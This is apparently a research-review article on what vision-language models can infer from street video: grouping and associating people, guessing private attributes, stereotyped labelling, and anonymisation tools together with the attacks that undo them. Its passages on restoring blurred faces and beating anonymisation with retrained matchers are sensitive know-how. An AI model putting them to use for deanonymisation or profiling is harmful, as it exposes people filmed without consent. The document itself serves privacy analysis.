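Following a group to the next camera requires re-identification. Zhang, Wei and Qian (2025), in *Group-CLIP Uncertainty Modeling for Group Re-Identification*, trained a specialist CLIP-based model for this and reached Rank-1 accuracy of 94.4%, 90.1% and 67.8% on three datasets. A group may lose a member between cameras, or its members may change places, so the researchers removed people from the groups at random during training. This taught the model to match a family of four to the same family with one child missing.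 As in MMReID-Bench, somebody had already marked out the groups. If a system wrongly merged the family with the protesters at camera A, it would then search for a group of nine that doesn't exist.

### Being together and knowing each other

A courier and a customer count as a group, so grouping people correctly doesn't prove that they have a relationship. In *FriendBench* (2026), Girard, Zheng and colleagues tested whether models can tell if two people already know each other. They used 20-second clips of 96 pairs, half already acquainted and half meeting for the first time. All the pairs were playing the same ice-breaker game, so models couldn't use the topic to tell which pairs knew each other.

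With picture and sound, the best model classified 66.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with 60.9% for the average person and 71.9% for a majority vote of about 30 people. With 96 pairs, the difference between the model and the majority could easily be chance. The model recognised 92% of the strangers but only 42% of the acquainted pairs, so it leaned heavily towards "stranger". That is the safer error if the output is used to list someone's associates. The best result from sound alone was also 66.7%, which suggests that the models gained little from watching people. A silent camera across the square would give them much less information than these clips did.

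Working out what a group is there for is harder still. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do the Details Help the Whole?*, fine-tuned small VLMs to choose among eight purposes, such as commuting, waiting or discussing, for people the researchers had already marked. The average F1 score, with each purpose weighted equally, was about 31. A model trained to list each person's actions before choosing a purpose scored 81 on commuting, 14 on waiting and 7 on discussing. The footage may limit the scores as much as the models do. A human or a strong VLM judged that the purpose could be worked out from the frames for only 336 of the 1,136 groups, most of which were people on their own. Even on those 336, the models scored no more than about 34.

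### Sorting people by a trait

Ordinary clustering sorts pictures by whatever similarity the embeddings capture, which may be clothing, posture or background. VLMs let the user choose the criterion. Kwon, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria*, had a VLM describe each picture in terms of the criterion. A language model then proposed names for the clusters and assigned each description to a cluster. The user sets the number of clusters and can reword the criterion if the result is poor.

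They tested this on 9,532 photographs of people doing things such as reading or playing the violin. The method put 77% of the pictures in the right cluster by action, 82% by place and 79% by mood, while an older method that couldn't take instructions scored 40%, 36% and 25%. Zhao and Mac Aodha (2025), in *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search*, improved on this by having a language model revise its list of visual concepts based on how cleanly those concepts separated the pictures. Their CLIP-based version reached 80%, 87% and 85%.

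In a sample of 160 pictures sorted by occupation, male craftsmen tended to be grouped with the labourers. After Kwon and colleagues added an instruction to ignore gender, the gender imbalance in the craftsman cluster fell from 27% to 4%. The fix was easy, but an operator would have to notice the bias first, and someone searching unlabelled street video has no correct labels to check the groups against.

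The same method could presumably sort people cropped from street video by placard, uniform or headscarf, and sorting by a trait like a headscarf would be profiling. But it was tested on photographs that people had chosen because they clearly showed an action. There seems to be no published test of trait clustering on street footage, where a person may be 84 pixels tall and most people are just walking.

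### Finding people who keep appearing together

Software has long looked for associations by counting who appears with whom. *CommuNety*, a system from 2020, recognises faces in a collection of photographs and counts how often each person appears with the target. It treats anyone who appears with the target at least once as a direct connection. *Face Clustering for Connection Discovery from Event Images* (2023) describes a method that clusters the faces from one event, without needing names, and links two people if they interact in at least one picture. With either rule, one wrongly matched face is enough to create a false connection.

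Police can already search for vehicles that travel together. Flock, which sells number-plate readers, offers a "Convoy Search" to "uncover vehicles frequently seen together", according to the ACLU, which argues that this amounts to tracking people's associations. In the version that Government Technology describes, the user enters a number plate and gets back the vehicles that often travel with it. This doesn't need a VLM, and a number plate is much easier to match across days than a person who has changed coats.

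No published study seems to have tested whether VLMs can find people who repeatedly appear together in street video across days. The re-identification results suggest this would be difficult. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues reached 46.9% accuracy across different days. If errors are independent, a system with that accuracy would match both members of a pair correctly only 22% of the time. Matching the two as a group might be more accurate, provided they were together both times.

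Even if a system matched people perfectly, it could group strangers who appear together by coincidence. Suppose 500 commuters who don't know each other cross the square every working day, each at a random moment in the same ten minutes. Any two of them have a 10% chance of crossing in the same minute on a given day. Over 20 working days, they have an 88% chance of doing so at least once and about a 4% chance of doing so five times or more. Since 500 people make 124,750 pairs, a system that required two people to appear together five times would report about 5,400 pairs of strangers as associates.

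## What can they infer about the people and groups they see?

A camera can record that two people are walking together, but a system that reports their income, beliefs or voting choices has to infer these from other things in the picture.

Some details are visible, such as the courier's green box, a passer-by's headscarf or somebody's rough age. A model may get these wrong when the figure is 84 pixels tall, but a better camera would help. A model usually has to guess occupation, income and marital status from context, such as the box or an expensive pram. It can reasonably infer a protester's politics from their placard, but not from their face. Sexual orientation and a tendency to commit crimes can't be read from a person's appearance at all, even with a better camera.

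Physiognomy is the belief that faces reveal character. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) traces it from ancient Greece to Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century criminologist who claimed that criminals had recognisable physical features. More recent studies have reported correlations between faces and political or sexual orientation. Critics reply that the software detects how people present themselves, which varies between cultures. For example, gay people may choose more vibrant backgrounds for their profile pictures, a clue that would be missing on the square, where everybody has the same background.

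*Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) compared how seven VLMs and 12 Montreal residents described 100 street scenes, half of them computer-generated. Most models matched the residents better on physical features than on impressions, and they tended to do best where the residents agreed with one another. Even the best model, Claude Sonnet, averaged only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

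### Whose answer counts as right?

To score a model's guess about somebody's ethnicity, researchers need to know the right answer, but many datasets contain only annotators' guesses. FairFace, a widely used collection of face pictures, sorts people into seven racial groups according to how annotators perceived them. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore treats accuracy on FairFace as agreement with its labels. For example, if annotators labeled a woman with a Thai mother and a Mexican father as Southeast Asian without asking her, a model that gave the same label would be marked correct, while an answer based on her full family history might be marked wrong.

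High scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. A model that learned from captions written by people may have learned to guess as people do. Scores also depend on the number of categories, because fewer categories leave fewer ways to be wrong. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that a specialist FairFace classifier classified race correctly about 90% of the time in another set of photographs, but with only four categories to choose from.

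Labels for visible things also contain mistakes. In *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) asked three open VLMs whether each of 8,000 pictures revealed any of 67 private attributes, such as a person's age group. One annotator had labelled each picture. For each attribute, the researchers then rechecked 50 pictures where all three models had found it and the annotator hadn't. The models were right in 64% of the age-group cases but only 18% of the gender cases, where many of their mistakes involved statues, dolls and drawings. Agreement among three models is therefore weak evidence that the human label is wrong.

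Asking people about themselves is a better way to get the right answers, though it limits a study to those who volunteer.

### The study of 508 personal videos

*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba could infer a video maker's gender, age, education, marital status, income, place of residence and occupation. The study used 508 videos that 58 people in China had already published on social media. Half of the videos lasted less than 26 seconds. The inputs were full videos, 15 sampled frames or single frames. Sixty other people tried the same task on ten videos each.

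One paper concludes that VLMs have a "superhuman" ability to infer private attributes, but its most striking example counts only the cases where the model gave an answer. GPT-4o-mini, shown single frames, was right about occupation 76.9% of the time, compared with 29.9% for people. It answered "unknown" 96.5% of the time, so its accuracy can only refer to the remaining 3.5%, which is about 3 right answers per 100 videos (0.769 × 3.5 = 2.7). People never abstained on occupation and got about 30 per 100 right. Qwen-VL-Max abstained on 24% of the videos and was right on 35% of the rest, or about 27 per 100.

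The table repeats this calculation for every attribute. The last two columns give right answers per 100 attempts, and the final one shows the best score for that attribute among 13 combinations of model and input.

| Attribute | Highest accuracy reported, leaving out "unknown" | People, right per 100 | Best model, right per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 91.7% | 67 | 62 (Qwen-VL-Max) |
| Age | 88.4% | 56 | 48 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
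| Education | 57.2% | 38 | 41 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Marital status | 93.8% | 48 | 25 (Qwen-VL-Max) |
| Income | 58.1% | 23 | 25 (Qwen-VL-Plus) |
| Place of residence | 45.9% | 21 | 28 (Qwen-VL-Max) |
| Occupation | 76.9% | 30 | 32 (Qwen-VL-Plus) |

People did better than the best models on gender, age and marital status. The best models got two or three more answers right on education, income and occupation, and seven more on place of residence, where people also abstained a third of the time. Choosing the best of 13 set-ups for each attribute makes the models look better than they are, since no single set-up led on every attribute. Qwen-VL-Plus did best on income and occupation but abstained on marital status 99% of the time.

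Both the people and the models did worse on marital status than they would have by always answering "single", which was correct about 52% of the time. The gender results have a similar problem. Of the 63 people who originally sent in videos, 39 were women, so if they all contributed equally, always answering "female" would be right about 62% of the time, the same as the best model.

Counting abstentions as misses slightly understates the models' performance, because "unknown" is often the sensible answer. Abstaining may also suit a user who doesn't need to profile everyone. At GPT-4o-mini's rates, a company with a million pictures would get 35,000 guesses about occupation, about 27,000 of them right and 8,000 wrong. That could be useful for advertising but would be alarming in police work. It doesn't show that the model beats people, because the 3.5% it answered may be the easy cases, such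 as somebody filming in a classroom, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how people did on those alone.

The human comparison has its own weaknesses. People made 600 judgements, six per video, so they apparently saw only about 100 of the 508 videos. The participants were 23 years old on average, and their individual accuracy on occupation ranged from 7% to 61%. They also relied on stereotypes, choosing marketing or sales 16% of the time although under 2% of the right answers were in that category.

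### Does the order of events matter?

A video could reveal more than a photograph because it shows what people do over time. To test this, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the video frames before giving them to Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The model's accuracy at inferring marital status fell from 72% to 61%, and at inferring occupation from 43% to 39%. They take this as evidence that the model follows behaviour and doesn't just recognise objects.

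The evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues don't mark either drop as statistically significant, and accuracy on income rose from 18% to 23% after shuffling. In the main comparison, the model answered the marital-status question for only about one video in ten, or 50 videos, and scored 88% with the frames in their normal order. The two marital-status scores without shuffling therefore differ by 16 points, more than the 11 points the researchers attribute to shuffling.

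The models' explanations didn't establish which information they used. When a model guessed where somebody lived, it often cited a mobile phone as important evidence, but hiding phones in the video raised its accuracy by 8.6 points, so seeing them had made its guesses worse. Hiding people lowered accuracy on occupation by 7 points and on age by 6, but made no significant difference to accuracy on income or education. The model seems to have relied on the surroundings to guess income and education.

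The person profiled was the one who made the video, not a passer-by, which matters for street video. That person chose what to film and sometimes showed their own home or workplace. In one case the model inferred that the maker was a woman partly from slow, low-angle camera movements. A fixed camera on the square captures no such clues about the people it films. *EgoPrivacy* (2025), a test based on first-person video, also profiles the person wearing the camera.

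Distance would lower accuracy further. Average accuracy fell from 44% in close-ups to 37% in long shots, defined as those in which a person fills less than 10% of the frame. The distant adult in camera A's picture, 84 pixels tall and perhaps 30 wide, fills about 0.1% of the frame.

### Inference from rooms and photo albums

The idea that a VLM could profile somebody who isn't in the picture goes back at least to Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues' *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024). They showed seven models pictures from Reddit, many of rooms, and asked about the person who had posted each one. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available VLM, was right 77.6% of the time overall and 76.4% when no part of a person was visible. In one example, a football team's logo on a dormitory wall pointed to Wisconsin.

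These figures can't be applied to an arbitrary picture, because the 554 labels cover only traits that the researchers could work out themselves when they looked at the pictures. They also dropped any label that the poster's recent comments contradicted. The test does show that GPT-4V could do most of what a patient human investigator could, for much less money. Processing the whole set cost $12, compared with about $1,400 for the human labelling.

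Income was GPT-4V's weakest attribute, at 46%, and was also among the hardest in the 2025 videos. However, a reasonable refusal to guess lowered a model's score in 2024 but could raise it in 2025. For example, Tömekçe and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Pro 52% for identifying people's sex, after it often replied that it couldn't tell from a picture without a person in it.

A newer test, described in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses ten photographs from the lives of each of 251 volunteers, who also supplied the right answers for 12 attributes, including health, income and personality type. The paper's system first has a VLM examine the photographs one at a time and in groups of three. A language model then combines the findings and queries the VLM about anything still missing. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system scored 90.5 out of 100 and took about three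 and a half minutes per volunteer, while people scored 75.5 and took eleven and a half minutes.

For most attributes, a near miss earned partial credit, so a score of 90.5 doesn't mean that 90.5% of the answers were right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also graded how close the answers on occupation, region, age and personality type were to the truth, including some of its own answers. The volunteers had picked photographs that subtly reflected their traits. Some replaced their own photographs with similar public ones to protect their privacy, which probably made the clues more typical than those in a real album.

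With a simpler method, Claude's score rose from 62 with five photographs to 80 with ten. A city that matched the courier across several cameras would also collect more pictures, but most would show the same jacket and box. Ten photographs from an album may show a kitchen, a holiday and an office party.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested models on invented social media profiles. Adding pictures to the text raised the average score for inferring sex from 18.5 to 92.9. Sex is usually apparent from a picture of the person, so this gain is weak evidence that pictures would help as much with income or beliefs.

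### From a neighbourhood to a person

Street footage can also show a good deal about the area itself. *CityLens* tests how well VLMs can estimate social and economic conditions in 17 cities, using one satellite picture and ten street views of each area. Its developers collected data on household income but didn't include it among the final 11 tasks. The tasks closest to income are estimating house prices and the share of residents with a bachelor's degree.

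In the main test, the VLM scores each street view for 13 visible features, such as trees, pavements and heavy vehicles. The software averages the scores for each area, and a simple statistical model, trained on areas where these figures are known, predicts them from the averages. The table gives R², the share of the variation between areas that the predictions explain. An R² of zero means the predictions are no better than giving every area the average. UrbanVLP and UrbanCLIP are specialist models for city images.

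| Model | Building height | House prices | Residents with a degree | Violent crime | Average, 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanVLP | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| UrbanCLIP | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

All five did best on building height, which is visible in the pictures. The three VLMs explained at most 17% of the variation in house prices and 10% of the variation in violent crime. They are small or medium-sized open models, and the method reduces a street to 13 numbers, so a stronger model that reasoned about the pictures directly might do better. But as with people, estimates get worse when the camera records less direct evidence of what is being estimated.

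Even a perfect estimate for an area is weak evidence about a particular person in it. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring a person's traits from a group figure the ecological fallacy. Suppose 60% of the residents around the square have a degree, and a system therefore labels every passer-by a graduate. The label will be wrong for 40% of the residents. If half the passers-by come from places where only 30% have a degree, then 45% of all passers-by are graduates, and the label will be wrong for the other 55%.

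A correlation that holds across areas can be reversed for individuals. If richer areas order more takeaway food, the number of delivery boxes in street views may rise with average income. A system could correctly learn that these boxes indicate a wealthy area, but if it applied the same rule to the courier carrying one, it would classify a low-paid worker as rich.

A VLM can make this mistake without formal area statistics. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model estimated a video maker's monthly income at 8,000 to 12,000 yuan, partly because the video showed a high-end shopping mall. But many people in expensive places are there to work. The video was about the mall's air conditioning, and the model had inferred that its maker was an engineer.

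### Stereotypes and unequal errors

When a picture contains little evidence, a model that has to answer will fall back on associations from its training data. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2025) showed this by having five small open models choose an occupation for each of 420 cropped faces from FairFace. The list of 32 occupations included "Criminal". Nobody knew the people's real occupations, so the test could measure only who got which label, not whether the labels were correct.

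The models chose "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" more often for women, and "Criminal" and "Business Owner" more often for men. They labelled Indian women homemakers or social workers more often than women of any other group. One model cited a smile as evidence that a man was an engineer and that a woman was a homemaker. It also linked a turban to "Criminal", while another model linked one to "Homemaker". Asking for reasons lowered the peak count for "Criminal" from 8 to 5, but these numbers are too small to show that reasoning helps. The instructions told the models to choose a label despite the limited context. A system that let the models abstain might produce fewer stereotypes, at least in answers to direct questions.

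A model can refuse to say whether someone is gay and still associate certain looks with being gay. Datta and colleagues asked two commercial image models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, whether people in 150 computer-generated portraits were gay or straight. Both consistently refused. The researchers then asked the models to edit faces so that the people looked gay or straight, without adding flags, symbols or other people. Google's model almost never refused. OpenAI's refused 17% to 30% of these requests, depending on the set of faces, and sometimes gave different answers to the same request.

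They trained ordinary image classifiers to tell the two kinds of edited pictures apart. The classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time, compared with about 50% when both sets came from the same instruction. Further tests that controlled for background, zoom and facial expression led to the same conclusion. The models had introduced the difference while editing the same portraits, so the classifiers were detecting a consistent stereotype, and their accuracy doesn't show that sexual orientation is visible in a face. A camera operator who searched for people who "look gay" might find people who match that stereotype, whatever their orientation.

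The evidence on whether these models rely on racial stereotypes is mixed. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested what models say about the values of people pictured in religious settings. Across six models, scores were about the same whether or not a person's apparent race fitted the stereotype for the setting, such as a Middle Eastern person in a mosque. Models that relied on racial stereotypes should have scored higher when it did. Gemma 3 still treated groups differently, scoring between 0.25 and 0.42 when the person was white, depending on the setting, and 0.64 for a Middle Eastern person in a mosque.

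Bias may also depend on the trait being inferred. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o tended to place people in higher social and economic categories than they belonged to. In a system that decides who gets financial help, that error would hurt poor people most, even if it were equally common in every ethnic group.

Models misidentify some ethnic groups far more often than others. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* reports that two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LaViDa-Dream, labelled 73% to 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. They also tended to label Latino faces as white or Indian. Part of this comes from ambiguous labels, since neighbouring groups overlap in appearance. But if a city used such a model to count who visits a park, it would count most Southeast Asian visitors as East Asian. Öztürk and colleagues found that face matching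 also has unequal errors, so a system that both matches and profiles people could fail the same group at both tasks.

### How a profile can harm people it doesn't name

A wrong inference can hurt the person it concerns. In *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about AI inferences from social media videos and recorded fears that included harm from mistaken judgements. But a profile can also cause harm without being about any particular person.

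Suppose the city deletes all the video from the square and keeps only hourly counts of people wearing headscarves. Nobody can identify an individual from the counts. But if the police respond to the counts by stopping more women in headscarves on Friday afternoons, they harm women who wear headscarves, including some the camera never filmed. Deleting one woman's footage would not protect her, because the police would be acting on a pattern and not on her record. This is the case for group privacy, the idea that a group has an interest in how others profile it, beyond each member's interest in their own data.

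A profile can harm people even when it is wrong about the group it describes. Datta and colleagues note that 66 countries criminalise same-sex activity. In those countries, a model's false picture of what gay people look like would endanger anyone who resembled it. Mushkani warns that work linking impressions of a city to particular places can also stigmatise neighbourhoods and groups.

But group statistics are often useful to the group. A council can't decide where to put ramps without knowing where wheelchair users go, and it's hard to prove that police stop one ethnic group too often if nobody records ethnicity. A ban on all group profiles would block these uses too. Mushkani's benchmark avoids some of the problem by recording things like "presence of mobility aids" and leaving out ethnicity and gender. That works well for ramps, but a label for something visible, such as "headscarf",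 can still easily stand in for a religion.

Errors distort the results more when the group is small. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people who cross the square belong to a religious minority. A model correctly labels 90% of them from their clothes and wrongly labels 10% of everyone else as members. It will count 45 members and 95 outsiders, a total of 140. About two thirds of the people it labels don't belong to the minority, and the total is nearly three times the group's real size.

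## Can the same models remove identities from footage?

A city that wants to publish the square's footage for traffic research must first hide the people in it. VLMs can help, mainly by judging what needs hiding. In the systems described here, specialist detectors still find most of the people, and an image generator repaints them.

### What a blurred face leaves behind

Blurring a face doesn't hide a courier's green box, a number plate, the company name on a jacket or the way somebody walks. Software that matches whole figures hardly needs the face. Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generative Video Anonymization*, using 50 clips from OpenHumanVid, a collection of videos of people. They took pictures of a person from the first 40% of a clip and searched for that person in the last 40% of every clip. A specialist matcher ranked the right clip first 95.0% of the time in the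 original footage, and 97.5% of the time after DeepPrivacy2, an older anonymisation tool, had replaced every face with a generated one.

This search was easy because the clothes hadn't changed and some of the background probably matched too. On a second set of clips, which museum visitors filmed with camera glasses, the matcher scored only 29.4% on the original footage. Replacing the faces made no difference to that score either.

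### Recovering a blurred face

The blurring itself can also fail. Gaussian blur, the most common kind, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which smears the detail but leaves some information behind. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) reported that a neural network trained on blurred faces could pick the right person out of 40 more than half the time. But *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) argued that nobody could recover a strongly blurred face, because the detail was gone and restoration software could only invent a plausible substitute.

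Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*, got round this by using other photographs of the same people. Their system, Revelio, identified 93 of 97 heavily blurred faces (95.9%). The conditions favoured the attacker. The pictures were high-quality portraits of 50 celebrities, 256 pixels square, and each celebrity had other photographs in a reference set of 28,000 images of 6,084 people. The restoration model had been trained on that reference set, with the same strength of blur.

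That model is a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing random noise step by step. Its output varies from run to run, so Revelio made 50 restored versions of each face, found the nearest person to each in the reference set, and chose the name that came up most often. Without restoration, the recogniser identified none of the heavily blurred faces, while one retrained on blurred faces identified 51.5%.

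Most people on a street would not be in a reference set of celebrities. Revelio correctly classified about 92% of 97 photographs of people outside the set as unknown. The people in the other 8% would presumably be given the name of somebody who looks like them. Revelio can still produce a sharp face for an unknown person, which a friend or colleague might recognise. These restorations were less faithful than those of people in the set.

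None of these tests used a face seven pixels wide in compressed street video. Saving lightly blurred faces as JPEG files cut Revelio's accuracy from 100% to zero, but accuracy recovered to 88.7% when the researchers retrained the system on compressed pictures. Compression may therefore protect faces only until attackers train for it. Zhai and colleagues suggest covering the whole face with a solid square, which leaves nothing of it to restore.

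Some face blurs can be undone without AI. Tech Policy Press' *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces So How Do We Protect People Now* describes a criminal who, nearly 20 years ago, posted photographs with a spiral blur over the face. Somebody undid the blur by running the same Photoshop tool in reverse, which led to an arrest.

### How CAIAMAR decides what to hide

CAIAMAR, which Aufschläger and colleagues presented in March 2026, is meant to hide anything in a still street image that could identify someone. It begins with a fixed routine for people and number plates. A detector outlines each person, and a VLM (Qwen2.5-VL-32B) describes the person's build, pose, viewpoint and activity but invents new clothing colours. An image generator then fills the outline with a new person in the same pose. Police and other uniformed staff keep their official colours.

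A separate detector finds number plates, which CAIAMAR only blurs. The blurring is a weak point because plates use a small set of characters. Zhai and colleagues cite earlier work that used the same property to recover blurred text in documents.

The VLM then looks for other identifying details, which requires some judgement about context. Lettering on a road sign is public information, but lettering on a front door or a plumber's van may help identify a particular person. The VLM lists up to five such details at a time, and the software zooms in on each one to trace its outline before the generator repaints it. The VLM checks the picture again, with the repainted areas blacked out so that it doesn't flag them twice. If it finds anything else, the cycle repeats, up to three rounds.

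On 1,525 European street pictures, the VLM found 1,107 details that the fixed routine had missed. Of these, 57% were vehicle markings and 38% were signs with text. The VLM also found windows with a view into a home. Nobody checked these against human judgement, so it's unclear how many needed hiding or how many others the VLM overlooked.

In a separate test on 2,989 pictures in which people had marked the private regions, the VLM-led method covered only 26% of the private pixels, and 47% of what it covered wasn't private. A specialist model trained on the same kind of pictures covered 78%, and 19% of what it covered wasn't private. Faces and bodies dominate that test, and VLMs are bad at tracing outlines, which is a good reason to use a detector for people, as CAIAMAR's fixed routine does.

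The language models that coordinate the work also make mistakes, such as reporting a task as finished without having started it. The software checks for this, but in one example a sign was still visible after the third round.

CAIAMAR averaged 133.5 seconds per picture on a machine with two data-centre graphics cards. A city would need about 134 such machines to keep up with one camera at one frame per second. Aufschläger and colleagues recommend it for batch processing, not live video.

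### Is 16.9% a low figure?

Aufschläger and colleagues measured the remaining risk by simulating an attacker who uses original pictures of people to search for them in an anonymised gallery. The gallery held 5,332 pictures of 700 people from CUHK03, the Hong Kong campus dataset. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures. A lower FID means the anonymised pictures resemble the originals more closely as a set. FADM is another system that repaints whole bodies.

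| Method | Right person ranked first | Right person in top five | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 73.1% | – |
| FADM | 33.4% | 52.9% | 33.3 |
| CAIAMAR | 16.9% | 31.0% | 20.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 9.4% | 15.1% | 178.5 |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 8.6% | 12.7% | 59.7 |

CAIAMAR cut Rank-1 accuracy from 62.4% to 16.9% and produced the most realistic pictures. But 16.9% is still roughly 120 times better than chance, since a random guess among the 700 people in the gallery would be right about 0.14% of the time. An investigator who checked the top five matches would find the right person in nearly a third of searches.

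Part of the explanation is that CAIAMAR keeps each person's build and pose so that the pictures stay useful. It also follows the detector's outline tightly, which may leave a fringe of hair or the edge of a bag visible, and anyone the detector misses stays in the picture unchanged. The published results don't show how much each of these causes contributes. A description-based matcher such as cRID could help identify which clues survive.

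The attacker in this test was also weak, because the researchers trained it only on original pictures. CAIAMAR uses open models, so a real attacker could run it on their own pictures and train a matcher on thousands of before-and-after pairs. In Zhai and colleagues' test, retraining raised recognition of heavily blurred faces from zero to 51.5%. The 16.9% is therefore closer to a minimum than to a worst case.

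Retraining could also change the order of the methods, because blur, which looks safer than CAIAMAR in the table, lost much of its protection against retrained attackers. Even without retraining on anonymised pictures, an attacker's success depends heavily on how it was trained. On Chen, Thaqi and colleagues' clips, a network trained on general photographs found 36.8% of the people behind a whole-body blur, but the same network found 78.7% after training to match people.

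### Finding private text

Text in an image can identify someone more directly than clothes can. *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VisShield, a VLM fine-tuned to find private text in pictures. The user defines what counts as private, such as names and phone numbers. The model returns a box round each instance, and the software fills it with a plain colour. Letting users define private text is useful because a number that means nothing on a street may be a patient's record number in a hospital.

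VisShield's F1 scores were between 94 and 100 for eight kinds of text, including names, addresses and medical record numbers. It did about as well on photographs from collections it hadn't trained on. However, the private text in these tests was fake, and software had printed it flat onto the pictures in one of six fonts, whereas a real name badge may be creased, tilted or half hidden by a strap.

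The text was also large, at 3% to 9% of the size of the picture. If that refers to height, the smallest text in a frame 1,080 pixels high would be 32 pixels tall. On the far side of the square, where a metre spans 48 pixels, that would be about 67 centimetres, the size of a shop sign. The scores are therefore weak evidence about badges, letters or phone screens in street video.

Even a model with a very high score can leave private items visible when a picture contains several. Each test picture had between four and ten. If a model finds 97% of them and its misses are independent, it will leave at least one visible in about a fifth of the pictures with seven items.

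### Changing the identity but keeping the expression

A solid square over a face also hides where the person is looking and whether they are smiling. *Identity-Decoupled Anonymization for Visual Evidence in Multi-modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) describes a system that tries to keep those details. Its encoder splits a face into two codes, one for identity and one for things like pose, expression and gaze. The system then replaces the identity code with a dissimilar one from a gallery of real people's faces and generates a new face. That face might resemble someone in the gallery, who could then be mistaken for the person filmed, for example at a protest.

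Face recognition models re-identified 2.8% of the new faces in celebrity photographs, compared with 42.1% of blurred faces. LLaVA-1.5, an older VLM, correctly answered 88.2% of questions about the original photographs, 85.4% about those with new faces and 49.3% about those with blurred faces.

The 2.8% re-identification rate is probably too optimistic, because the researchers tested the system with the same three recognisers they had trained it to fool. When they trained it against only one, the rate rose to 19.4%, which suggests that the protection works poorly against recognisers it was not trained to fool. The paper also gives two different results, 1.8% and 2.6%, for the same slower version of the system on the same photographs.

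An attacker retrained on pairs of original and altered faces reached 7.9% against this method and 29.7% against iFADIT, the strongest rival. So the method seems to resist retrained attackers better than earlier methods do, at least on neatly cropped faces. It doesn't alter bodies, and nobody tested it on video.

### What video adds

A video gives the software many more chances to fail than a single image does. If a detector misses the courier in one frame in a thousand, and the misses are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one of the 750 frames of the half-minute ride shows the real courier. In practice, misses tend to come in runs, for example when the picture is blurred, so fewer videos would show the real courier, but those that did would show them for longer. Even one clear frame can reveal who the courier is throughout the video, because anyone who recognises them can follow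 the replacement figure through the remaining frames.

MOSAIC, a system by Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, has two defences against missing a person in some frames. First, after another model has marked everything that looks human, a VLM classifies each candidate as a real person, a picture of a person, a shadow or uncertain. MOSAIC masks the uncertain ones too, because hiding some background unnecessarily does less harm than exposing somebody. Second, it fills gaps of up to 20 frames (0.8 seconds at 25 frames a second) by estimating the person's position from the frames before and after.

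Without the gap-filling, body matching on the museum clips rose from 12.2% to 14.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the VLM, it fell to 7.4%, because the generator then also repainted paintings and sculptures, changing more of each frame. On these clips, the VLM mainly protected the artwork. On a shopping street, it might protect advertising posters in the same way.

The replacement also has to stay the same from frame to frame. *ReGenHuman* (2026) notes that tools made for single pictures let the invented person's appearance drift over time. MOSAIC avoids this by repainting up to 81 frames together. It plans only one new identity per clip, based on the main person, so it's unclear how much the replacements for twenty people crossing a square would differ from one another.

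But a consistent replacement can still be tracked. Suppose the city gave the courier the same invented body at cameras A and B. Traffic researchers could then see how people move through the centre, but a neighbour who knew that the courier crossed the square at 12:04 could also find the replacement at that minute and follow it for the rest of the day. MOSAIC picks a new identity for each clip, which makes the two appearances harder to link but also removes the journeys that the traffic researchers wanted to study.

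The processing is also slow. Repainting an 81-frame museum clip took a median of 409 seconds on a high-end graphics card. At that rate, a full day's footage from one street camera would take about 126 days.

### How much usefulness does privacy cost?

Chen, Thaqi and colleagues compared several methods on the same OpenHumanVid clips. The middle columns of the table show how often three kinds of attacker found the right person. Action similarity measures how closely an action-recognition model's outputs for the altered and original clips agree. The last column shows how many of the original people a detector could still find.

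| Method | Body matching | Face matching | Gait matching | Action similarity | People still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 98.4% | 83.0% | – | – |
| DeepPrivacy2, faces only | 97.5% | 22.4% | 76.6% | 86% | 96% |
| Blur, whole body | 78.7% | 68.2% | 61.7% | 56% | 81% |
| ReGenHuman | 63.8% | 26.3% | 70.2% | 78% | 92% |
| DeepPrivacy2, whole body | 33.1% | 4.9% | 74.5% | 61% | 93% |
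| MOSAIC | 24.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% | 61% | 90% |
| Grey mask, whole body | 6.1% | 4.1% | 21.3% | 45% | 8% |

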